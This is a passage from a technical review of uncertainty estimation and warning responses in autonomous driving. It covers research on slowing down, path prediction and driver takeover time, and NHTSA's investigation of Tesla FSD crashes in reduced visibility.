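The CARLA study also measured how safely each network drove without warnings. The car started about 10 metres from a roundabout and had to take the first exit while staying within set boundaries. All the training drives took place at noon in clear weather, but the test included other conditions.

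Variational inference had a safety probability of 0.91, and most failures were caused by the car veering into the centre lane. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior, reached only 0.766. The team attributed the additional departures to its wide spread of predictions, which may both help a warning system and make the driving worse.

Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training conditions. It scored 0.87 across all conditions except rain, and 0.58 with rain included. That drop would be expected if a third of the drives were in rain and nearly all of those failed. The team suggests using such tests to decide where more training data are needed. The roundabout test had no system to stop the car when the network was unsure, so it didn't show whether the dropout network became less confident in the rain.

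### A racing car with five speed settings

In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) tested slowing down when a network is unsure on a real driverless racing car, built for a student competition. A camera and a laser scanner locate the coloured cones that mark the track, and a planner chooses the steering angle and speed. A separate network classifies the track ahead from the camera image, and its uncertainty can only reduce the speed that the planner requests. This network does not steer, so a wrong classification cannot by itself take the car off the track.

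The seven classes are straight (less than 15 degrees of deviation from the car's heading) and easy (15 to 35 degrees), medium (35 to 60) and hard (over 60) turns to either side. The classifier is a random-set neural network, which can assign belief to a single class or to a set of classes. For example, it might assign 0.4 to "left-medium" and 0.6 to the set "left-medium or left-hard". Dividing the 0.6 equally between the two classes gives ordinary probabilities of 0.7 for left-medium and 0.3 for left-hard, from which the program calculates the entropy.

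The team had only 735 images for training and validation. On 184 test images, the random-set network classified 139 correctly (75.5%), compared with 125 for a conventional network and 104 for a Bayesian one. Most mistakes confused neighbouring turns in the same direction. The entropy then sets the speed:

| Entropy | Share of requested speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
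| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | 0% (full stop) |

These thresholds must be in bits, because the highest possible entropy for seven classes is 2.81 bits, or 1.95 in natural logarithms. They are also very high. The car would still run at full speed if the network divided its probability equally among four classes (2 bits of entropy), or between a hard left and a hard right (1 bit). It stops only when the network is about as uncertain as if six of the seven classes were equally likely.

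Entropy also doesn't depend on how different the classes are, as Haas and Hüllermeier pointed out. Nothing in the rule therefore makes the car slow down more for a worse mistake. When the network mistook a hard right turn for an easy left, the average entropy was 2.31, which would reduce the speed to 80%. When it mistook a hard right for a medium right, a much less dangerous error, the average was 2.45, which would reduce the speed to 60%. These averages may come from one or two images each, because the whole test had only 45 errors.

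Manchingal and colleagues show the speed requests from two drives. On a regular track, the car ran close to the requested speed for the first 35 seconds, slowed briefly in some turns over the next 15 seconds, and nearly stopped several times in the last 30. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, the entropy was often above 2.6 between about 15 and 45 seconds, and the speed request repeatedly fell almost to zero.

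The car therefore slowed down much more on the confusing track, as intended. But the team does not report how many errors this avoided or how many slowdowns were needless, and does not compare the results with driving at full speed. The near-stops on the regular track could be false alarms or sensible caution in difficult turns. Checking whether the classifier was wrong at those moments would help show which.

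### Steering for ten possible roads at once

A car can also use uncertainty without waiting for a flag. *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision* (Trisovic, Carron and Zeilinger, 2025) presents a controller that keeps the car within the boundaries of several possible roads at the same time.

The program first finds the centreline in images from a camera that also measures depth. It describes the curvature κ at distance *s* along the road as a sum of smooth steps, each marking a change from one curvature to another:

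$$\kappa(s) = \kappa_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{a_i}{1+e^{-c_i(s-b_i)}}$$

Here κ₀ is the starting curvature, *aᵢ* the size of a change, *bᵢ* its position and *cᵢ* its steepness. To represent uncertainty, the program adds random noise to these parameters 100 times and reconstructs the road each time. It keeps the versions that stay within 10 cm of the estimated centreline and selects those that differ most from the estimate. The 10 cm limit is slightly above the largest estimation error in earlier simulations, 8.8 cm.

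The controller then looks for a single sequence of steering and throttle commands that would keep the car on every selected road over the next 35 time steps, or about 1.2 seconds. The car carries out the first command, takes a new image and repeats the process. If one selected road curves slightly more to the left than the others, the car has to leave extra room for that possibility.

The team tested this in simulation with a 200-gram model car on a track 50 cm wide, so the edge is 25 cm from the centreline. They ran ten drives with each number of roads:

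| Roads considered | Average deviation from the centreline (cm) | Largest deviation (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.37 | 22.61 |
| 5 | 3.48 | 21.08 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 17.57 |

With ten roads, the smallest distance from the car's centre of gravity to the edge of the track rose from 2.4 to 7.4 cm. However, the centre of gravity stayed on the track in these drives even when the controller used a single estimate. On another track, considering five roads reduced the average speed from 1.49 to 1.47 metres per second, a little over 1%.

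On that second track, the largest deviation was 19.0 cm with the 10 cm limit, but 22.6 cm with a 5 cm limit and 22.4 cm with a 20 cm limit. If the limit is too small, the sampled roads may not include the real one. If it is too large, the controller has to account for unrealistic roads and may choose a worse path.

A physical car might need a limit in the range that did not help. Trisovic and colleagues recorded images from a small car on a laboratory track one metre wide and estimated the road from them afterwards. The largest error was 29 cm, or 58% of the distance from the centreline to the edge. The corresponding limit on the simulated track would be about 15 cm, and the largest deviation with that limit was 21.6 cm. The controller provides no formal guarantee of safety and has not yet steered a physical car using these estimates. In simulation, it was given the car's exact position and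 the width of the road, and there were no obstacles.

Calculation speed is less of a problem, since the small car's computer took at most 24 of the 33 milliseconds between images to consider ten roads. But all the sampled roads are slight variations of one estimate, so they cannot represent a fork or the two ways around a box. If half of them did go left and half right, no single steering sequence could follow both, and the controller would have to slow the car before they separated.

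### How quickly can a person take over?

Handover relies on a person who may not have been watching the road. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of takeover time in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. People took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over once in the experiment and when the request included a sound or vibration. Holding a device or doing another visual task made them take longer. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that takeover alerts reduced takeover time by 64.7% and head-up displays by 14.8%.

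Average takeover times in such experiments are typically a few seconds, but a safety system has to allow for slower people too. Takeover times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) warns that some people may take much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions come from these outliers. It adds that participants know they are in an experiment, and that the analysis covers how soon people took over but not how well they drove afterwards.

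Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) studied both in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. In a simulator, 57 drivers did a memory task while the car drove itself on a motorway with a 100 km/h limit. Seven seconds before the car would have hit a collision scene ahead, they received three beeps and a text message as the signal to take control and change lanes. After exclusions, the team analysed 466 takeovers.

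Drivers who were more alert and looked at the road more often pressed the takeover button sooner. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, meaning the driver's ability minus the demands of the situation. Drivers with less spare capacity steered, braked and accelerated more abruptly. A driver who takes over quickly may therefore still swerve too hard.

The car also cannot easily predict how much time a given driver needs to take over. Even with questionnaire answers and eye-tracking data, the best statistical model's predictions of takeover time had a root-mean-square error of 1.1 seconds. These drivers were well prepared, because each of their nine drives included a takeover request within the first minute. Someone who has been reading for two hours may do worse.

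The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for handover from automated lane-keeping systems. These systems drive in place of the person on motorway-type roads, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins an emergency procedure, such as a controlled stop, but it can begin at once after a severe failure. The regulation also requires the car to switch off any display the driver is using for other activities when it makes the request. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds.

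The flags tested so far give less time than this. In the table, the distances are for a car at 100 km/h, although the simulated cars drove much more slowly:

| Flag or takeover allowance | Seconds | Metres at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles before simulated failures | 1–3 | 28–83 |
| Dropout sampling, clearest separation before crashes | 3 | 83 |
| SelfOracle, latest flag that counted | about 4 | 111 |
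| Takeover allowance used by Bojarski and colleagues | 6 | 167 |
| Takeover request in Liang and colleagues' study | 7 | 194 |
| Normal minimum under UN Regulation No. 157 | 10 | 278 |

Some individual flags came earlier, but none of these methods reliably gives a person 10 seconds.

### Why slowing down tolerates false flags

Even a short warning helps if the car responds by slowing down. Suppose a warning comes when a car travelling at 100 km/h is three seconds from a bend that it will steer through badly. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² reduces its speed to 59 km/h by the start of the bend, leaving about a third of its kinetic energy. Braking at 4.6 m/s² stops it just before the bend. A person who needs six seconds to take over couldn't do so in time to slow the car before the bend.

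False flags are also much less disruptive when the car slows down than when it hands control to the driver. If each one makes the car drive at 90 instead of 100 km/h for ten seconds, the delay is about one second. On the earlier estimates for five hours of motorway driving, an ensemble would raise 18 false flags and dropout 180, so the journey would take about 18 seconds longer with the ensemble and three minutes longer with dropout. With handover, the same flags would interrupt the driver every 17 minutes with the ensemble and every 100 seconds with dropout. A driver interrupted that often would gain little from automation and might start to ignore requests to take over.

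The 28% false positive rate from the 2018 study would make handover unusable. But at the same rate, driving 10% slower on the flagged frames would reduce the average speed by less than 3%, although a real car would have to smooth the changes in speed.

The trade-off can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the share of flags that are correct, *B* the harm that the response prevents after a correct flag and *C* the cost of responding to a false one. Responding is worthwhile if

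$$pB > (1-p)\,C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{B}{C} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

About 5% of the ensemble's flags are correct, so responding to them is worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct response is more than 19 times the harm of a false one. For dropout, with 0.5% correct, the benefit has to be more than 199 times the harm. Preventing a crash is easily worth 199 one-second delays, but an unnecessary handover can itself cause a crash. If one in 200 handovers did, a car using dropout flags would cause about as many crashes as it could prevent.

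The cost of a false flag also depends on how strongly the car responds. Hard braking on a clear motorway can cause a rear-end collision, and a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard for everyone behind it. The main differences between the responses are:

| Response | Warning needed | Cost of a false alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a wider margin | None, since it is always active | Slightly slower driving | Fails if none of the sampled roads resembles the real one |
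| Slow down | Any warning helps | About a second of delay | The car still follows the wrong steering command |
| Stop | About four seconds of hard braking from 100 km/h | A blocked lane or a rear-end collision | Unsafe in fast traffic |
| Hand over | Six to ten seconds | An interrupted driver and a possible bad takeover | Often too late |

A car can combine these responses in order, from least to most disruptive, as with the three warning levels in CARLA. It can begin to slow down at the first weak sign of uncertainty, when most flags are false, and return to normal speed if the next images are clear. If the uncertainty persists, the car is already moving more slowly when it alerts the driver, so the driver has more time to take over or the car needs less distance to stop.

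## Networks that output a path instead of an angle, in research and on public roads

A steering angle describes only the present moment. Many recent end-to-end networks instead predict a path, a list of positions that the car should reach over the next few seconds, and a controller works out the steering and speed. A program can check the path against nearby obstacles before the car follows it, so a predicted collision gives some lead time even without an uncertainty estimate. But a wide density over paths is harder to interpret than one over angles, because much of the spread may come from choices that are all safe.

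### What a path contains

A path includes speed as well as direction. If the predicted positions are half a second and 7 metres apart, the car should travel at about 50 km/h. If the gaps shrink towards zero, the car should stop. A network that outputs only a steering angle cannot indicate that the car should stop before the box.

Researchers usually score a path by its average distance from the one the human driver took. Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, object that this measure does not separate safe paths from dangerous ones. A path half a metre to the left of the driver's may run through an empty lane and one half a metre to the right may hit a cyclist, yet both have the same error. Training on distance alone therefore does little to teach a network to avoid the cyclist in particular. An uncertainty score that predicted this distance perfectly would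 also rank the two paths equally.

### A probability for each manoeuvre and a spread for each moment

A mixture density network can be extended from one angle to a whole path. Let *yₜ* be the car's position at future moment *t*. With *m* possible manoeuvres and *T* moments, the predictive density is

$$\hat p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \pi_j(x) \prod_{t=1}^{T} N\big(y_t;\ \mu_{j,t}(x),\ \Sigma_{j,t}(x)\big)$$

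Here *πⱼ* is the probability of manoeuvre *j*, *μⱼ,ₜ* is the expected position at moment *t* if the car carries out that manoeuvre, and *Σⱼ,ₜ* describes the spread around that position. Abouelazm and colleagues use a density of this form for the paths of other road users.

The spread has to grow with time, because small errors add up. At 50 km/h, a heading error of one degree moves the car 24 cm sideways after one second and 73 cm after three. A constant error in curvature grows faster, with the square of the time. In *UnsDrive*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several path-predicting networks in a simulated mine. DiffusionDrive, which generates several candidate paths, was off by an average of 0.47 metres one second ahead, 0.84 at two seconds and 1.42 at three. A flag therefore needs a different limit for each time ahead, because a single limit of one metre would miss serious errors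 close to the car and constantly flag the far end of the path.

Multiplying the Gaussians also assumes that, for a given manoeuvre, errors at different moments are independent. If the position has a 95% chance of being inside its region at each of six moments, the formula gives a 74% chance that it is inside at all six. Real errors tend to persist, since a car that is too far left after one second is probably still too far left after two, so the true chance could be as high as 95%. The density can therefore be calibrated at every moment and still misstate the risk for the whole path. Some of the conformal methods avoid this by calibrating whole paths.

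Other road users cause a similar problem. Suppose two cars approach a narrow gap from opposite ends, and each is equally likely to go first. A network that forecasts each car separately gives a 25% chance that both enter the gap at once, though drivers nearly always avoid this. Abouelazm and colleagues' network instead predicts whole scenes, here one for each car going first, and gives each scene a probability.

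### Two safe paths with a large variance

In the earlier example of a box in the middle of the lane, a network predicts that the car will pass 2.2 metres to the left or right of the box, with equal probability and a standard deviation of 0.2 metres around each path. Either path leaves one metre between the car and the box. On another road, the network predicts a single path, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, that passes a parked lorry with 0.3 metres to spare.

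| Scene | Standard deviation of sideways position | Chance of contact on the chosen path |
|---|---|---|
| Box, with a path on each side | 2.2 m | Less than one in a million |
| Parked lorry, with a single path | 0.3 m | 16% |

A flag based on the total variance would trigger at the box but not at the lorry. To avoid this, a program can ignore the distance between the two manoeuvres and compare the spread around the chosen path with the space available. How the probability is split between the manoeuvres matters only if the car fails to commit to one. If the split is close to 50/50, slight changes between images could make the car switch sides repeatedly until it has no room for either manoeuvre.

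Abouelazm and colleagues build uncertainty about other road users into the choice of path. Their network gives every candidate path a cost at each future moment in each predicted scene. For the first part of the path, the planner uses the cost in the worst scene. After a set branching time, it uses the average cost across scenes, weighted by each scene's probability.

Suppose a pedestrian has a 90% chance of staying on the kerb and a 10% chance of stepping into the road. Driving on at full speed carries a penalty of 0.1 if the pedestrian stays and 1.0 if they step out, while slowing down carries a penalty of 0.3 either way. Full speed has the lower average penalty (0.19 against 0.30), but slowing down has the lower worst-case penalty (0.3 against 1.0). The planner slows down if the pedestrian is close, but keeps its speed and waits for better information if the possible conflict is further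 ahead than the branching time.

The worst-case rule counts a scene with a probability of 1% as much as any other, so it does not need calibrated probabilities. It fails only if the network has not predicted the dangerous scene at all. The weighted average for the later part, however, depends on calibration.

Training teaches the network to give each sampled path a higher cost than the human driver's path. The required margin grows with the distance between the two paths and rises sharply if the sampled path collides with something or leaves the road. The path that hits the cyclist must therefore have a much higher cost than the equally distant path in the empty lane. An outside monitor can also raise a path's cost to the maximum while the car is driving, for example when a traffic light sends a signal that it is red. An uncertainty flag could raise a path's cost in the same way, so that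 the car chooses another path instead of stopping.

On recordings of real driving, this planner's paths collided less often than those of SparseDrive, an earlier path-predicting network, and Alpamayo, NVIDIA's large driving model. This indicates better paths, but collision rates don't measure how well any of these models can distinguish its good paths from its bad ones. Measuring that would require a detection rate, a false positive rate or an AUC for the colliding paths.

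### UnsDrive: unseen ground as a risk

Zeng and colleagues designed their planner, UnsDrive, for open-pit mines. The roads there have no lane markings, and slopes, stockpiles and dust hide much of the ground. The network uses several cameras and laser scanners, and puts ground the scanners have not covered in a separate category instead of treating it as free.

The program divides the space around the vehicle into small cubes and traces the laser beams from the last few scans through them. A cube counts as observed in a scan if a beam passes through it or ends in it. Its visibility *V* is the share of scans that observed it. If the network gives the cube a probability *p* of containing an obstacle, the program calculates

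$$P_{\text{obstacle}} = V p, \qquad P_{\text{unknown}} = 1 - V, \qquad \text{risk} = P_{\text{obstacle}} + \alpha\, P_{\text{unknown}}$$

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the planner avoids unseen space. With four scans and α = 0.5, some examples are:

| Scans that observed the cube | Network's obstacle probability | Obstacle part | Unknown part | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
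| 1 of 4 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 1 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows show that a probable obstacle gets a lower risk if it stands in space that has only just come into view, such as the ground behind a stockpile. Raising α to 0.9 would remove this unwanted side effect, since the second row would then have a risk of 0.88. But empty-looking ground seen in one scan would have a risk of 0.68, and the truck might have almost nowhere to go.

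The uncertainty here concerns what the sensors have covered, not predictive variance or disagreement between networks. If the network mistakes a clearly visible rock for free ground, the visibility is 1 and the obstacle probability is 0, so the risk is 0.

UnsDrive produces its candidate paths by flow matching. It starts from a random set of positions, and the network repeatedly predicts which way to move them until they form a plausible path. Different random starts can lead to different manoeuvres. The process does not output a probability for each manoeuvre, though a program could estimate one by counting the samples that follow it. A scorer then rates each candidate by a learned measure of quality, with penalties for obstacles and unseen ground, and the vehicle follows the path with the highest score.

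Zeng and colleagues added the three parts of the system one at a time. The table gives the distance from the reference path and the collision rate on recorded data, each averaged over predictions one, two and three seconds ahead. The last two columns come from tests in which the planner drove in the simulator.

| Version | Distance from reference path | Collision rate | Driving score | Trips completed |
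|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.96 m | 0.39% | 76.14 | 55.12% |
| With unseen space as a category | 0.71 m | 0.26% | 79.37 | 63.89% |
| With a training penalty for risky paths as well | 0.58 m | 0.14% | 82.54 | 65.61% |
| With the scorer as well | 0.44 m | 0.10% | 84.25 | 68.56% |

The scorer reduced the average distance by 24%. About three-quarters of the gain came at the far end of the path, three seconds ahead, where the error fell from 0.93 to 0.61 metres. One second ahead, it fell only from 0.32 to 0.29 metres. A larger gain farther ahead is plausible because the candidate paths start at the same place and then diverge.

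In driving tests, the scorer raised the share of completed trips by about 3 percentage points, while the new category of unseen space raised it by almost 9. The study does not test the scorer without its penalty for unseen ground, so the scorer's learned measure of quality might account for all of its gain.

The collision rates are based on few cases. The whole dataset has 11,054 labelled frames, so even if the team had tested on all of them, the scorer's improvement three seconds ahead, from 0.23% to 0.19%, would amount to about four fewer collisions. The final version had a collision rate of 0.10% on recordings but still failed to complete 31% of its trips. Codevilla and colleagues found a similar gap between results on recordings and in actual driving with steering networks.

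UnsDrive also has no way to report that all its candidates are bad. The scorer learns from a loss that requires the candidate nearest to the reference path to outscore the others by a margin:

$$L = \sum_{k \ne \text{ref}} \max\big(0,\ s_k - s_{\text{ref}} + \text{margin}\big)$$

The loss depends only on the differences between scores within a scene, so a path with a high score in one scene is not necessarily safer than a path with a low score in another. The penalties for obstacles and unseen ground have a fixed scale, however, and an engineer could raise a flag when the best path's risk passes a limit. In thick dust, the scorer might also score a slow path higher if it stays on ground the scanners have covered, which would slow the truck without any flag. The team tested neither possibility, and all the results come from simulation.

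### Would better information change the plan?

A driving system's predictions about an object may be very uncertain even if the object has no effect on the car's path. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SIGMA that checks whether uncertainty affects the plan before responding to it. In simulation, the car can query a large vision-language model on a remote server, which identifies unfamiliar objects and suggests a manoeuvre. The reply takes time and computing power, so SIGMA sends a query only if it predicts that the answer will improve the plan.

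The car's detector gives each object a box and a Gaussian density for the box's position and size. The planner enlarges each box until the probability that it contains the object reaches a required level. With a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in both horizontal directions and a required probability of 95%, it adds 0.67 metres on each side. It then searches for the sequence of steering and speed commands that avoids the enlarged boxes with the lowest cost *J*, which includes deviation from the intended route and abrupt control changes.

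Next, the program samples possible true positions of the objects and plans again for each sample. The expected planning gain is the average share of the cost that the car would save if it knew where everything was:

$$\text{gain} = E\left[\frac{J(\text{enlarged boxes}) - J(\text{sampled positions})}{J(\text{enlarged boxes})}\right]$$

If a traffic cone stands on the verge, the cost is 50 with the enlarged box and 50 in all four samples, so the gain is 0 however uncertain the detector is about the cone. If two such cones stand on either side of a narrow gap, the enlarged boxes close the gap, and the detour has a cost of 50. In three of the four samples the gap is wide enough and the cost falls to 30, so the gain is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0)/4 = 0.30. The detector may be equally uncertain about each cone in both scenes, but its uncertainty can affect the plan only in the second.

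SIGMA sends a request if the gain outweighs the drawbacks of asking and the reply is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle. If the reply is late or gives an impossible path, the car continues with its own plan.

Chen and colleagues compared this with a car that never asks and with cars that ask at fixed intervals. On a 110-metre route with seven known vehicles and four unfamiliar objects, the average results over ten runs were:

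| Method | Time to finish | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 25.94 s | 124.54 m |
| Asks every 5 seconds | 24.09 s | 122.40 m |
| Asks every 5.5 seconds | 23.53 s | 123.84 m |
| SIGMA | 22.35 s | 121.85 m |

SIGMA made two requests, while the car with the five-second interval made four. Lengthening the interval to 5.5 seconds closed about a third of the gap in finishing time, so the timing of the requests matters, and a fixed schedule's poor result may be partly bad luck.

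In a second test, at a crossroads with an unfamiliar moving vehicle, the car that never sent a query failed every time because it treated the unfamiliar objects so cautiously that its planner could not find a way through. The car that sent a query every five seconds followed the slow vehicle and took 23.4 seconds, while SIGMA overtook the vehicle and took 17.3 seconds.

The evidence for safety is weaker than that for speed. With two unfamiliar objects on the route, SIGMA completed nearly all its runs, over 6% more than the next best method. Each method had 30 runs in that setting, so the difference is about two runs.

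Chen and colleagues also compared the detector's uncertainty with its errors on KITTI, a set of real driving recordings, by sorting detections into groups by predicted uncertainty. The average position error, on a scale from 0 for a perfect overlap with the true box to 1 for none, rose from 0.129 in the most certain group to 0.488 in the least certain. For individual objects the relation was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.405, so predicted uncertainty accounts for about 16% of the variation in error. Uncertainty and error also both increase with distance, so distance alone might predict error nearly as well. The team does not report coverage, so it is unclear whether boxes meant to contain the object 95% of the time actually do.

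SIGMA uses a separate flag for unfamiliar objects, which marks any detection with a confidence below 0.8. On test images with six kinds of object absent from the training data, it flagged 61% of the unfamiliar objects and 11% of the familiar ones. On the images that the team used to choose the threshold, it flagged 71% of the unfamiliar objects.

The planning gain has two shortcomings as a safety warning. First, it measures how much the plan could improve, whereas a warning should depend on how badly the current plan could go wrong. The same samples could provide this if the program counted how often the current plan leads to a collision. The second shortcoming is harder to fix, because the samples vary only the positions of objects that have been detected. A stationary car that the detector misses is absent from every sample and adds nothing to the gain.

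### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Missed vehicles are central to a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that projects a path from camera images while a human supervises. Tesla does not publish FSD's internal uncertainty estimates, so the case cannot be used to test any of the methods above, but it does show what happens when a warning comes too late.

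The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened the investigation on October 17, 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA at first described the possible defect broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

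NHTSA had identified nine crashes by March 18, 2026, when it moved the case to the next stage, an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and defines the problem more narrowly, as a failure to detect degraded vision and warn the driver. Tesla had introduced a system to detect degraded vision when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this system either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's records included further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

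Tesla began work on an update on June 28, 2024, a day after reporting the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. NHTSA notes that in April 2025 Tesla also announced a way of reading the cameras' raw photon counts, which it said eliminated the loss of vision in glare.

In fog, the warning has to respond to the fog itself, because an obstacle may appear too late for a handover to the driver. If the camera can detect a stationary vehicle only within 100 metres, a car travelling at 100 km/h will reach it 3.6 seconds after detecting it. That is enough time for hard automatic braking, but a handover may need six to ten seconds. A monitor that detects only fog could score misleadingly well in simulated tests of failure prediction, but it would be useful on a real road as long as it did not go off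 in every light mist.

NHTSA's second letter to Tesla asks for most of the figures needed to judge such a warning. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) had concentrated on how FSD performs in poor visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated July 2, asks much more about detection and alerts:

| NHTSA's request | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Time from when the obscured area comes into view until FSD recognises the problem | Delay in detection |
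| Time from detection to the driver alert, and from the alert until FSD switches off | Time left for the driver |
| Confidence value that triggers each alert | The threshold of the flag |
| Correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correct silences for two versions of the detector | Detection rate and false positive rate |
| Changes since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and any trade-offs | Whether fewer false alarms led to more missed cases |

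The letter also asks why a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In handover experiments, people took control sooner when the request included a sound. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying to drivers, but it may delay their response to real ones.

The nine crashes can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because NHTSA found them through crash reports. Nobody outside Tesla knows how often FSD warned a driver in time or how often it raised a false alarm. NHTSA has therefore asked for the distance driven each month with and without FSD. The crash count may also be too low, since Tesla told the agency that gaps in its own data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly. NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents.

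Tesla had until August 12, 2026 to reply to the July letter, which appears to be the latest public step in the investigation. The public may never see the detector's error counts, because Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the case were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.
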